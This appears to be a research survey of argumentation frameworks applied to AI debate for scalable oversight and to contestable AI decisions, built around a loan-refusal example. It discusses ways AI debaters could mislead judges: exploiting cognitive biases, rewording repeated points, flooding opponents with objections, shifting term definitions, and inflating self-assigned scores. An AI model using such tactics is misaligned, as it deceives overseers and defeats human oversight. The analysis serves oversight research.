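### Exact about a graph, conditional about the world

The two kinds of guarantee have different starting points.

| Setting | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
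|---|---|---|
| Grounded argument game | A winning strategy exists exactly when the argument is in the grounded extension | A finite graph that someone has already drawn |
| Original debate | Perfect play settles any question in PSPACE | Debaters with unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side usually wins, with little extra computing | A complete argument that humans could check; debaters who can predict human judgement |
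| Prover-estimator debate | At equilibrium, Alice is right on most questions | Stable decompositions; Alice can answer every subclaim |
| October 2026 protocol | Honesty is the best strategy on every question | Stable decompositions; Alice can answer every subclaim; an agreed rule for combining answers; many runs |
| Feature debate | $N$ rounds suffice if the answer depends on at most $N$ features | Both debaters know every feature; the judge updates correctly |

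The argument game needs no judge of truth, and a computer can verify its result exactly. But it treats a graph built on a forged letter just like one built on a genuine letter. All the debate results in the table assume a judge who can check the claim that decides the debate. In the loan dispute, a debater could point out that the confirming call did not come from the employer's number. A judge who can look up the number would then catch the lie, but debate does not help if nobody can check it. Irving and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss whose result nobody reveals.

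Debate theorems are also only indirectly about truth. The doubly-efficient, prover-estimator and October 2026 protocols define the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgements of the smallest claims. If a forgery would fool every human judge, the theorems guarantee that honest debaters can defend the answer based on it. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of human judgement as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

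### Are Dung's frameworks relevant to debate?

Kovařík and Carey think Dung's argumentation frameworks are less relevant to their work than other research on argument because the frameworks focus on non-monotonic reasoning, in which people can retract claims. The frameworks also take the language and structure of arguments as given, whereas Kovařík and Carey want to study how arguments relate to an underlying model of the world.

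The objection about retraction is weak. In Dung's theory, adding an argument can make a previously acceptable conclusion unacceptable, and AI debate depends on the same process. In the holiday debate, each new point about the passport changes which destination the judge favours. Kovařík and Carey's judge also changes its estimate as features appear. They call Prakken's 2006 introduction to persuasion dialogues particularly suitable for their purposes, and his dialogue systems let the parties retract claims outright. The objection is stronger when a debate concerns a fixed calculation, because if step 500 is wrong, no later argument will make it right.

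The objection about the world is much stronger, and structured argumentation answers only part of it. ASPIC+ derives attacks from premises and rules instead of taking them as given, but somebody still has to supply those premises and rules, and nothing in ASPIC+ connects them to the facts. For example, a rule that leads from an employer's letter to the conclusion that the employer asked for the training contains no information about how often people forge such letters. The treasure island example had the same problem, since one graph fitted two islands where different conclusions were correct.

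Probabilities can supply some of the missing connection. Under the probabilistic reading of DF-QuAD, each combination of sound and unsound arguments works like a possible world, so one can ask how often an argument is acceptable across those worlds. One could also study truth promotion by specifying the worlds in which the argument's conclusion is true. Somebody would then have to estimate all the probabilities and say how they depend on one another. Kovařík and Carey's proposal for richer debates has the same drawback. They suggest a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each fact depends on others, but concede that such a network is difficult to obtain and requires a lot of computation to use.

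The two approaches combine best in debates with commitments. Kovařík and Carey describe a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, in which the judge may inspect only one pixel. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a white cat's collar. They continue until one of them contradicts an earlier statement or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check, such as the colour of a pixel. Structured argumentation can identify contradictions between the debaters' statements, and inspecting the pixel lets the judge check a claim against the picture itself.

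Finding those contradictions depends on words keeping the same meaning. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could change a term's definition between subclaims, and that a judge who sees only the final subclaim might not notice. For example, a bank could use "employed" to mean "on the payroll" in one subclaim and "doing productive work" in another. Cross-examination can expose such a switch, but prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination. Translating the debate into ASPIC+ would help only if the translator noticed the two meanings and gave them different symbols.

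## Using an argument graph to help the judge of an AI debate

The debate theorems assume a judge who can settle the last disputed claim. Whether an argument graph would help real judges depends on the mistakes they make, and several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how well such judges perform.

### How well judges do now

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 human judges each picked a statement before and after the discussion. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

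In the basic debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single adviser who had to defend an assigned statement, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Combining the judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence gave higher accuracy, 65.3% after the debate compared with 45.8% before it. Having judges discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy further.

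Results for AI judges were mixed. When the instructions planted no belief about the topic, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. When its instructions planted a false belief, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. All these judges are older models, and they could already answer most of the questions correctly.

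Debate also did better than a single adviser in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged such claims with help from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. But the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. According to the published counts, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and in 37% when it did not. At those rates, a single adviser that defended the truth 70% of the time would have matched debate.

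Good scores with a single AI adviser don't show that relying on one is safe. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that current models mostly argue for the truth when they can choose which side to argue, so a judge who believed everything they claimed would score very well while providing no oversight.

A fairer comparison lets the single adviser choose its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does this with programming problems and grid puzzles, using weaker models as judges. In the debates, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better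 than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech instead of checking it. One judge checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

Debaters can also manipulate judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetoric designed to exploit cognitive biases shifts human judges towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.

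### Letting the advisers resolve their disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented in July 2026) replaces the contest between debaters with a joint search for the truth. Two AI advisers look for the crux of their disagreement, and at each turn each adviser either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The test used 620 expert-level exam questions on which exactly one adviser started with the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

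| Source of the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge with no help | 19.6% |
| Judge after a standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two advisers who did not interact | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6% |

The judges of standard debates did no better than picking an adviser at random, which would have been right half the time because one of the two answers was always correct. Disagreement resolution did better, mostly by taking the decision away from the judge. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Some of these agreements were "agreement traps", in which both advisers settled on the wrong answer.

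Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest adviser would threaten both methods. The result is therefore good evidence about how two honest models can pool what they know, but little evidence about how a weak judge can catch a lie.

### A debate with a dropped objection

Suppose the bank asks two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, to debate whether its loan refusal should stand, with an employee as judge. They start with the four familiar arguments. Alice argues for refusal (a) and objects that the letter is unsigned (c), while Bob relies on the requested training (b) and the logged phone call (d). Alice then points out that the call did not come from the employer's number (n). Bob speaks last and says that the employer confirmed the letter when it spoke to the bank's staff (d′).

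Bob's last statement repeats d in different words and does not answer n. Suppose the call was again a fraud and Alice is right. A tired judge may remember Bob's confident ending and forget the phone number.

An argument graph could record which points remain unanswered, restrict what the debaters may say, or calculate the verdict. All three uses depend on whether the program that turns the debate into a graph recognises that d′ repeats d.

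| Use of the graph | If the program merges d′ with d | If the program treats d′ as a new argument |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Shows n as unanswered, with Alice ahead | Shows n and d′ as unanswered, with Bob ahead |
| Rule on moves | Blocks d′, so Bob must answer n, try another line or concede | Allows d′, because it puts Bob ahead |
| Calculator | The refusal stands | The refusal falls |

### Recording what remains unanswered

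Modgil proposes software that shows people in a discussion who is currently winning and which statements someone must answer to change that. A debate judge could use the same display. In the example, it would highlight n for the judge, who could look up the number before deciding. It could also stop judges from overlooking an unanswered objection, and it might reduce the advantage of speaking last.

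Judges now have to keep track of all this themselves. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 39.1% of the systems it covers have a judge model decide the outcome, typically after reading the entire transcript. Some designers try to prevent mistakes through instructions. A judge's prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells the model to identify each point of disagreement, follow how the arguments develop and never credit the same argument twice. The debaters' prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) warns that repetition will be penalized. It is hard to tell whether a model followed such instructions, but anyone can check a record against the transcript.

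Using the graph as a record requires less of the text-to-graph step than the other two uses do. The step has to identify which earlier statement each new one answers, and the debaters could label this themselves, since every move in Prakken's dialogue systems replies to an earlier one. But the labels may be wrong. If Bob labels d′ as a reply to n, the record shows n as answered even if d′ doesn't address it. Someone other than the debaters would have to check that each reply addresses its target.

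The main new risk is that judges will treat an unanswered objection as a correct one. Alice could raise twenty trivial objections when Bob has only 100 words to reply. Even n might be harmless if the employer's personnel manager had called from a mobile phone. Judges may also keep doubting an argument after a reply has defeated the objection to it, as people did in the reinstatement experiments. Listing every objection, answered or not, could increase that doubt.

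The benefit of an argument graph probably depends on the task. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals changed few verdicts about code and puzzles, so a record of rebuttals would add little there. Such a record is more promising for long disputes in which the decisive point comes late.

### Restricting what debaters may say

If the graph determines which moves are allowed, Bob cannot end on d′. He is losing once Alice has made argument n, so he has to answer it, find another defence of b or concede. This could prevent judges from giving extra credit to a repeated point, and from losing track of the argument when a debater changes the subject.

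Prakken's relevance rule alone would not block d′, because d′ changes who is winning if the program misclassifies it as a new argument against c. The program therefore has to detect reworded repetition during the debate.

Mistakes are more serious here than in a record, because the judge never sees what the program blocks. Suppose Bob had last said that the personnel manager called from her mobile phone and that the bank's clerk recognised her voice. A program that noticed only that he had mentioned the call again might block the one statement that answers n. It would be safer to mark a suspected repetition and let the judge decide whether to hear it.

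Debate experiments have mostly limited the number and length of turns. Carro and colleagues also required each debater to stay consistent with one general position on the topic. Disagreement resolution changes the permitted moves more, by letting an adviser adopt the other's answer, much as Prakken's systems let a party concede. Its higher accuracy is some evidence that the permitted moves matter, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the advisers' goal from winning to finding the truth. A model trained only to win has little reason to concede, even if the rules allow it.

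### Calculating the verdict

A calculator applies a semantics to the finished graph and gives the judge a result to adopt or overrule. Grounded semantics accepts n, then c, then a, so the refusal stands. In a numerical version that uses the earlier base scores and a score of 0.9 for n, DF-QuAD gives the refusal a strength of 0.55, just above the bank's threshold of 0.5.

An argument graph could help a judge who understands each exchange but loses track of how the exchanges affect the overall outcome. Language models have the same difficulty, and longer reasoning may not fix it. In the ranking tests by Sanayei and colleagues, DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did no better than the average of the four general-purpose models on the jury play, and worse than all of them on the short debates. A program can compute the outcome from the graph exactly, provided the graph is right.

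An argument graph cannot correct bad judgements about individual exchanges. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe earlier experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Opinions on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that argumentation frameworks determine which arguments survive, but not when a claim has passed enough checks to be accepted. In their own protocol, a passed check counts as evidence only if it had a known chance of exposing a false claim. For example, if someone falsely claims that a conference schedule meets all of 50 requirements, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the error. An unattacked argument in a debate doesn't meet this standard, because nobody knows how likely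 the opponent was to find any flaw in it.

The calculator depends more on the accuracy of the text-to-graph step than the other uses do, because every argument, every arrow and every decision to merge two statements can change its result. If the program treats d′ as a separate argument that nobody has attacked, the strength of the refusal drops from 0.55 to 0.30. If the program keeps d′ separate but records that n attacks it too, the strength is 0.52, so Bob still gains slightly by repeating himself.

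Numerical methods also need someone to assign the base scores. In the software that accompanies *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), the agent that writes an argument also scores it. A debater trained to win would learn to give its own arguments the highest score, so a debate needs an independent scorer.

Even an honest scorer can unintentionally decide the case. If the scorer gives n 0.7 instead of 0.9, the strength of the refusal falls just below 0.5, which reverses the decision. A judge who sees only the final number would not know how close the result was.

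### A language model that rules on each exchange

Another design has a language model rule on every exchange and uses the rulings to update a graph. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, do this in a system called CHAL, which they designed for questions without an agreed answer. An adjudicating model scores each challenge and each rebuttal from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics. Each side's total is

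$$\sigma = w_L\,\sigma_L + w_E\,\sigma_E, \qquad w_L + w_E = 1,$$

where the weights $w_L$ and $w_E$ determine how much logic and ethics count. A challenge succeeds if its total exceeds the rebuttal's by at least a set margin, and the defender must then weaken its position. If the margin is too small either way, the exchange stays unresolved.

In the loan debate, such a model would consider n and d′ together and could rule that d′ does not answer the objection. A record based on the debaters' own labels would not show this. But the rulings depend on the adjudicator's values. Giovannelli and Kent had an empiricist and a supernaturalist agent debate whether free will exists. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered only logic, and the supernaturalist did better when the adjudicator considered only duty-based ethics, although the supernaturalist's arguments were similar in both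 cases. CHAL makes the weights explicit, but whoever sets them can influence who wins.

CHAL can also reward repetition. It computes the strength of an agent's overall position from the average strength $\bar s$ of its $m$ active claims:

$$s = \bar s \cdot \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

A single claim of strength 0.8 gives 0.40, but five rewordings of it at the same strength give 0.67 unless a challenger gets the copies removed or weakened.

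A formal graph still requires the judgement that CHAL leaves to its adjudicator, because someone has to decide whether d′ attacks n. But each arrow is a separate claim that the parties can dispute, and once they have settled the arrows, a fixed rule determines the result.

### The missing experiment

Some systems give a language model the result of a graph computation before it answers, but no published experiment appears to have given a formal argument graph to people judging an AI debate.

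The closest study is about how people use explanations from a single AI. In *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 204 people each answered 15 reasoning questions, read an AI's reasoning and then reconsidered their answers. Some saw the reasoning as text and others saw it as an argument map with the same content. On five of the questions, the AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

On verbal logic puzzles, the map reduced the share of wrong AI answers that people followed by 14 percentage points. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the reduction was 20 points. On visual pattern puzzles, the share of AI errors that people corrected fell by 23 points with the map. On both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format they did worse with, so researchers shouldn't rely on judges' opinions to choose a format.

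The verbal result is encouraging for debates, which are also verbal. But the study had no opponent, and no program computed which arguments survived. GPT-5.4 produced the map and the text from the same reasoning, so any objection missing from that reasoning was missing from both.

A test with debate judges would need questions with known answers that the judges cannot answer alone, and debates long enough for points to get lost. Researchers would randomly assign each judge to one of five conditions:

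- the transcript alone
- the transcript with a written list of the arguments and replies in the graph
- the transcript with a graph that marks unanswered points
- the transcript with the same graph and its computed verdict
- the transcript of a debate in which the graph restricted the moves

The written list is an essential control because any aid that makes judges go over the debate again might improve their accuracy. Researchers should also score the computed verdict by itself. If it is right more often than the judges who saw it, those judges are wrongly overruling it.

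Someone other than the debaters has to build the graph, since Bob could leave out the arrow from n to d. A trained annotator or a separate model could build it without access to the right answer. If two people or models built each graph independently, the researchers could measure how often their graphs lead to different verdicts. In some debates, the researchers should also insert an error into the graph, such as separating d′ from d, to see whether judges notice.

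Accuracy alone would be a misleading outcome measure, because a display could raise it just by making judges trust models that happen to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer when the AI argues for it, and $p_\bot$ is the same for the wrong answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so the AI does better by arguing for the right answer. For two identical debaters who speak simultaneously, this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge. If they take turns, as Alice and Bob do, researchers have to run each debate twice, swapping the positions the second time.

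The debaters should also know how the graph works and have time to practise against it; otherwise, the test might miss tactics such as rewording old points or flooding the opponent with objections. Each condition would need about 360 judges, each reading one debate, to detect an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% with 80% power. That is roughly four times as many as in the basic debate condition of the October 2026 study. Weaker AI models would be cheaper judges, but in that study they responded too differently from people to replace them.

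## Contesting and correcting an AI decision through its argument graph

A debate judge uses an argument graph before the decision, but a refused loan applicant sees the graph afterwards and wants the decision changed. To help the applicant, the graph has to show why the system refused the loan, and correcting a mistake in the graph has to correct the refusal.

### Three things to contest

Leofante and colleagues define contestable AI as requiring an explanation, grounds for the challenge, interaction and redress. They also distinguish three possible targets of a challenge, which the table illustrates with their example of the bank that treats any career break as an interruption.

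| Target | Objection | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| One output | "I should have got the loan" | None, though one helps |
| The reasoning behind it | "My training break should not count as an interruption" | How the model reached this decision |
| The whole model | "No bank should treat every break as an interruption" | How the model decides in general |

A bank manager or regulator could make the last objection without a particular applicant in mind. Redress might then mean adding an exception for training and parental leave to the bank's rule.

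Many explainable AI methods give people too little information to challenge a decision. A common method lists the features that most influenced the output. An applicant who took parental leave would learn that the career break counted, but not that the model treats any break as the end of continuous employment. Only that rule shows that the model disadvantages people who take parental leave. Other methods show applicants what they could change to get a different result, which is little help if the decision was wrong. Leofante and colleagues also want explanations to be robust, so that two applicants with similar files do not receive very different reasons.

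### What EU law requires

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people affected by a solely automated decision based on a contract or consent the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) describes the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The existing text still applied in late 2026, because EU governments had only just agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision, but it does not itself include a right to have the decision corrected. Article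 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify those systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so its practical effect before then is uncertain. Neither law requires an argument graph, and a bank could probably comply with both by having a competent employee review contested decisions and explain them clearly in a letter.

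### From claim to verdict in four steps

ArgLLMs, the method of Freedman and colleagues, turn a claim into a verdict as follows:

1. **Generate arguments.** A prompt instructs a language model to write one short argument for the claim and one against it, or to reply that it has no convincing one. In the deeper version, the model then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
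2. **Assign base scores.** A second prompt asks for the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that each argument is valid and makes a compelling case for or against its target. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. **Compute the strength.** A gradual semantics, normally DF-QuAD, combines the scores.
4. **Apply a threshold.** The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

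A user can intervene after the second step. In one example, the system had wrongly labelled a claim false. The user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowered its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for contesting and correcting an AI decision through its argument graph. Users can move a slider to change a score or add a supporter or attacker. They can also type an objection into a chat window, and the language model turns it into an argument and decides where it belongs. The application limits graphs to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading users, but each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a full graph still has 73 arguments.

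### What the formal properties promise

Freedman and colleagues define two contestability properties for trees, in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim. An argument is "pro" if that path contains an even number of attacks and "con" if the number is odd. In the loan dispute, the claim is the refusal (a). The complaint about the signature (c) is pro, and the training (b) and the phone call (d) are con.

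The first property concerns base scores. If someone raises the base score of an argument $\beta$ and changes nothing else, the claim's old strength $\sigma$ and new strength $\sigma'$ must satisfy

$$\beta \text{ pro} \Rightarrow \sigma' \ge \sigma, \qquad \beta \text{ con} \Rightarrow \sigma' \le \sigma.$$

The second property requires the same when someone adds a new pro or con argument. DF-QuAD satisfies both.

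So a challenge never moves the result in the wrong direction, but the properties do not determine how far it moves. If the bank raised the score of its signature complaint from 0.6 to the maximum of 1, the refusal's strength under DF-QuAD would rise only from 0.31 to 0.35, and the applicant would still win. A challenge can also have no effect, since the inequalities are not strict.

Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions, which require the strength to change. The change can still be too small to reverse a decision, as when the phone call did not overturn the refusal under quadratic energy.

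The guarantees also apply only to trees. Suppose the payroll records show that the employer paid the applicant throughout the break, but at half the usual salary. The records support the claim that the break was for work, but they also support refusing the loan because the applicant's income was too low. Raising the records' score could then strengthen or weaken the refusal, and the properties don't guarantee either result.

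### Changing the weights of the arrows

An applicant may accept every argument and every base score but disagree about how much one point matters to another. Yin and colleagues address this by changing the weights on the arrows. Their "contestability problem" is to find weights that would give an argument the strength the user wants.

The method first calculates how sensitive the decision's strength is to each weight. For an arrow $r$ with weight $w(r)$ and a decision $\alpha$, this is the derivative $\partial \sigma(\alpha) / \partial w(r)$. In the loan dispute under DF-QuAD, with all weights at 1, the derivatives are −0.49 for the training's attack on the refusal, −0.27 for the phone call's attack on the complaint about the signature, and 0.07 for that complaint's attack on the training. From these values, the two sides can see where an argument about relevance would make the most difference.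 The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that brings the decision's strength closer to the target, keeping each weight between 0 and 1, and repeats the calculation until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

Yin and colleagues prove that any strength between the lowest and highest attainable values is attainable. They tested the search on random graphs without cycles, some with up to 100 arguments and others with a layered structure like a small neural network. The target was always halfway between the two extremes. The search reached it every time, though it sometimes had to restart from different weights, and its average running time never exceeded 12.5 seconds.

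For the loan, the attainable range runs from 0.24 to 0.80, which includes the bank's threshold of 0.5. The same four arguments with the same base scores can therefore justify either decision. The bank could restore its refusal by halving the weight of the training's attack, which raises the refusal's strength to 0.55. The program would find such weights as readily for the bank as for the applicant, because it takes the desired strength as an input and does not check whether anyone has a good reason for wanting it.

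Changing the weights also cannot resolve every disagreement. In the paper's opening example, a film is rated 0.827 and a user wants 0.3. Given the published scores, no choice of weights can bring the rating below about 0.78, because the arguments connected to it are too weak. This user would have to contest the film's base score or add new arguments.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

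Local contestation changes the graph for one applicant. If the bank's system builds a new graph for each applicant, it may repeat the same mistake in later cases. Global contestation changes something the system reuses, so a correction prompted by one case affects others.

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, introduce ArgEval, a system that supports both. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first read the relevant parts of four clinical guidelines and listed the possible treatments. Dejl and colleagues kept nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned. For each treatment, the model then built a general graph of arguments for and against it, with base scores and a condition for each argument stating which patients it applies to.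 For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard 100-point scale of everyday functioning.

For each patient, the model only extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet, along with any arguments beneath them, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment. A doctor who disagrees can change a general graph, a condition or the instructions for extracting facts, and the change applies to every patient it fits.

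The test used 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three genetic test results, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. Pairing each description with nine treatments gave 3,240 recommendations to score. An algorithm supplied the correct labels using rules that an oncologist had informed and reviewed, so the test measured agreement with those rules rather than patient outcomes.

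Dejl and colleagues ran 16 versions of ArgEval, eight on each of two small open models. They compared these versions with an adapted form of ArgLLMs and with the plain models, which rated each treatment directly from the guidelines and the patient's description. The table shows the share of scores that matched their labels.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.878 | 0.863 |
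| Adapted ArgLLMs, 4 versions | 0.843–0.868 | 0.822–0.862 |
| ArgEval, treatments start at 0.5, 4 versions | 0.691–0.849 | 0.789–0.882 |
| ArgEval, model sets the starting score, 4 versions | 0.443–0.692 | 0.628–0.769 |

The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than either plain model, but only two of the 16 versions beat the plain model they were built on. The settings that scored best on Qwen3-30B, at 0.882, scored only 0.701 on gpt-oss-20b. Someone choosing a version without the labels could easily have picked a bad one. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a flaw in a general graph affects every patient, which would explain the wide variation. ArgEval's clear advantage is efficiency, since even its wordiest version generated less than half as much text as the less wordy plain model.

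The scoring rule was also lenient. A "recommended" label matched any score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" 0 to 0.5. If the endpoints count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. This leniency may have helped the versions in which treatments start at 0.5, because a treatment with no applicable arguments keeps that score. A separate measure of how well each method ranked the treatments is harder to satisfy this way. The best version scored 0.977 on it, where 1 is perfect, and the plain models scored 0.953 and 0.958.

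### One patient, two corrections

To test global contestation, Dejl and colleagues examined the recommendations for one patient from a version with a middling match rate of 0.801. The version correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy, but it ranked the higher dose and surgery, both unsuitable, above a suitable chemotherapy drug.

The two mistakes had different causes. The graph for the higher dose contained the right objection, that the lower dose usually suits elderly patients better, but the supporting arguments outweighed it. Dejl and colleagues slightly raised the objections' scores and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5. The graph for surgery was correct, but the model had not classified a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as meeting the conditions for the arguments against operating. The researchers fixed this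 by clarifying the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract.

The match rate across the whole dataset rose from 0.801 to 0.878, or about 250 more correct recommendations. This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other cases. The graph also made it possible to tell a badly weighted argument from a misread fact.

The conditions were favourable, though. A third of the patient descriptions had a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction for one such patient was bound to affect many others. Real patients vary in more ways. The researchers also made the changes for only one patient, and they knew the correct labels when they did so. No doctors or patients used the system, and Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

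A wrong correction would spread to other cases as easily as a right one. The definition of global contestability requires only that a challenge *can* improve results on other cases. If one doctor wrongly lowered the score of an argument against surgery, every patient the argument applied to would get a worse recommendation.

### How far the explanation is faithful

Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the verdict follows from it. They compare it to a decision tree, whose rules are all of its reasoning. A language model's answer does not have to follow from its written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the answer.

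The claim is correct for the third and fourth steps of the method, but only if the graph determines the decision. If a bank used another model to refuse the applicant and then had ArgLLMs produce a graph with the same result, the graph would not explain the refusal.

The first two steps are opaque. The graph doesn't show why the model wrote these arguments and not others, or why, in the example about Kepler's works, the argument for the claim got 0.85 and the argument against it got 0.70. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given it $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.575$. The reported strength was 0.75, so the claim must have started at about 0.71. The two arguments together added only about 0.04 to the model's unexplained initial confidence in the claim.

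This gap could hide discrimination. Suppose a model reads a whole loan application, including the applicant's sex, and gives "The break was training the employer asked for" a score of 0.7 for men and 0.5 for women. Each applicant would receive a graph that correctly derives the decision, but sex would not appear in either graph. An auditor could find the problem only by comparing cases, for instance by changing the sex on an application and running the model again. The auditor would need to run each version several times, because ArgLLMs sample the model's output with some randomness, so identical applications could produce different graphs.

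ArgEval narrows the gap because its model writes and scores the general arguments before it receives any patient's data, so a patient's sex cannot influence those scores. An auditor can search the general graphs for conditions that mention sex and compare the extracted facts with the patient's file. A language model still produces the general arguments and scores without further explanation, but a hospital can have experts review nine graphs once, which is far easier than reviewing 3,240.

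### A sound challenge or an insistent one

None of these methods checks whether a challenge is justified. Suppose the phone call had never happened. Under DF-QuAD, the refusal then has a strength of 0.576 and stands. If the applicant moves the slider for "The break was training the employer asked for" from 0.7 to 0.95, its strength drops to 0.496 and the applicant gets the loan without offering any new evidence. This change still satisfies the formal properties, because the strength moved in the direction the applicant wanted.

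Leofante and colleagues require a challenger to give grounds, and insisting on a higher score is not a ground. One remedy would therefore be to let the parties add arguments but not change scores. Little would be lost, because a good reason for changing a score can usually be stated as an argument. The user who lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.5 had spotted a fallacy, and could instead have added "This reasoning is fallacious" as an attacker with a strength of 0.44. Under DF-QuAD, this has the same effect if nothing else attacks or supports the faulty argument. The other side can then see the objection and answer it.

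The new argument still needs an independent scorer, preferably one that does not know how the score would affect the decision. The scorer could also ask the critical questions for that type of argument, such as whether the employer really made the call. An applicant cannot answer these questions by repeating the claim.

Demanding evidence can be unfair, because the party with the weaker case on paper may just have less access to the records. An applicant who doesn't know about the bank's call log can only insist that the decision is wrong. If the applicant makes a specific objection they can't prove, such as "My employer told you about this by phone", a fair system would treat it as a reason for the bank to search its own files.

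Global corrections deserve a stricter test because they affect people who had no part in the dispute. Before accepting one, the bank could recompute its past decisions with the changed graph and see which ones change. If the applicant proposes giving unsigned letters more weight, the bank would see every other case in which the extra weight changes the decision. This would reveal proposals that seem reasonable only for the person making them. Repayment records could also help, although the bank has none for the people it refused.

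An experiment could measure how well a system distinguishes sound challenges from those that are merely insistent. Researchers would plant errors in half the decisions, ask people to contest all of them as hard as they could, and count how many wrong decisions were corrected and how many right ones were overturned. A system that gave every challenger the requested result would correct 100% of the wrong decisions and overturn 100% of the right ones. The published tests of edge weights and of ArgEval measured only whether a change achieved its aim or improved the results, and neither included a challenger who was wrong.

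## Whether argument graphs make language models more accurate

A bank might accept slightly less accurate decisions if applicants could contest them, but it would want to know how much less accurate they were. Researchers have measured this difference since 2024, mostly by comparing a language model that answers through an argument graph with the same model answering directly. The graph sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it, and much of the apparent gain comes from parts of the system other than the argumentation.

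### The original ArgLLMs results

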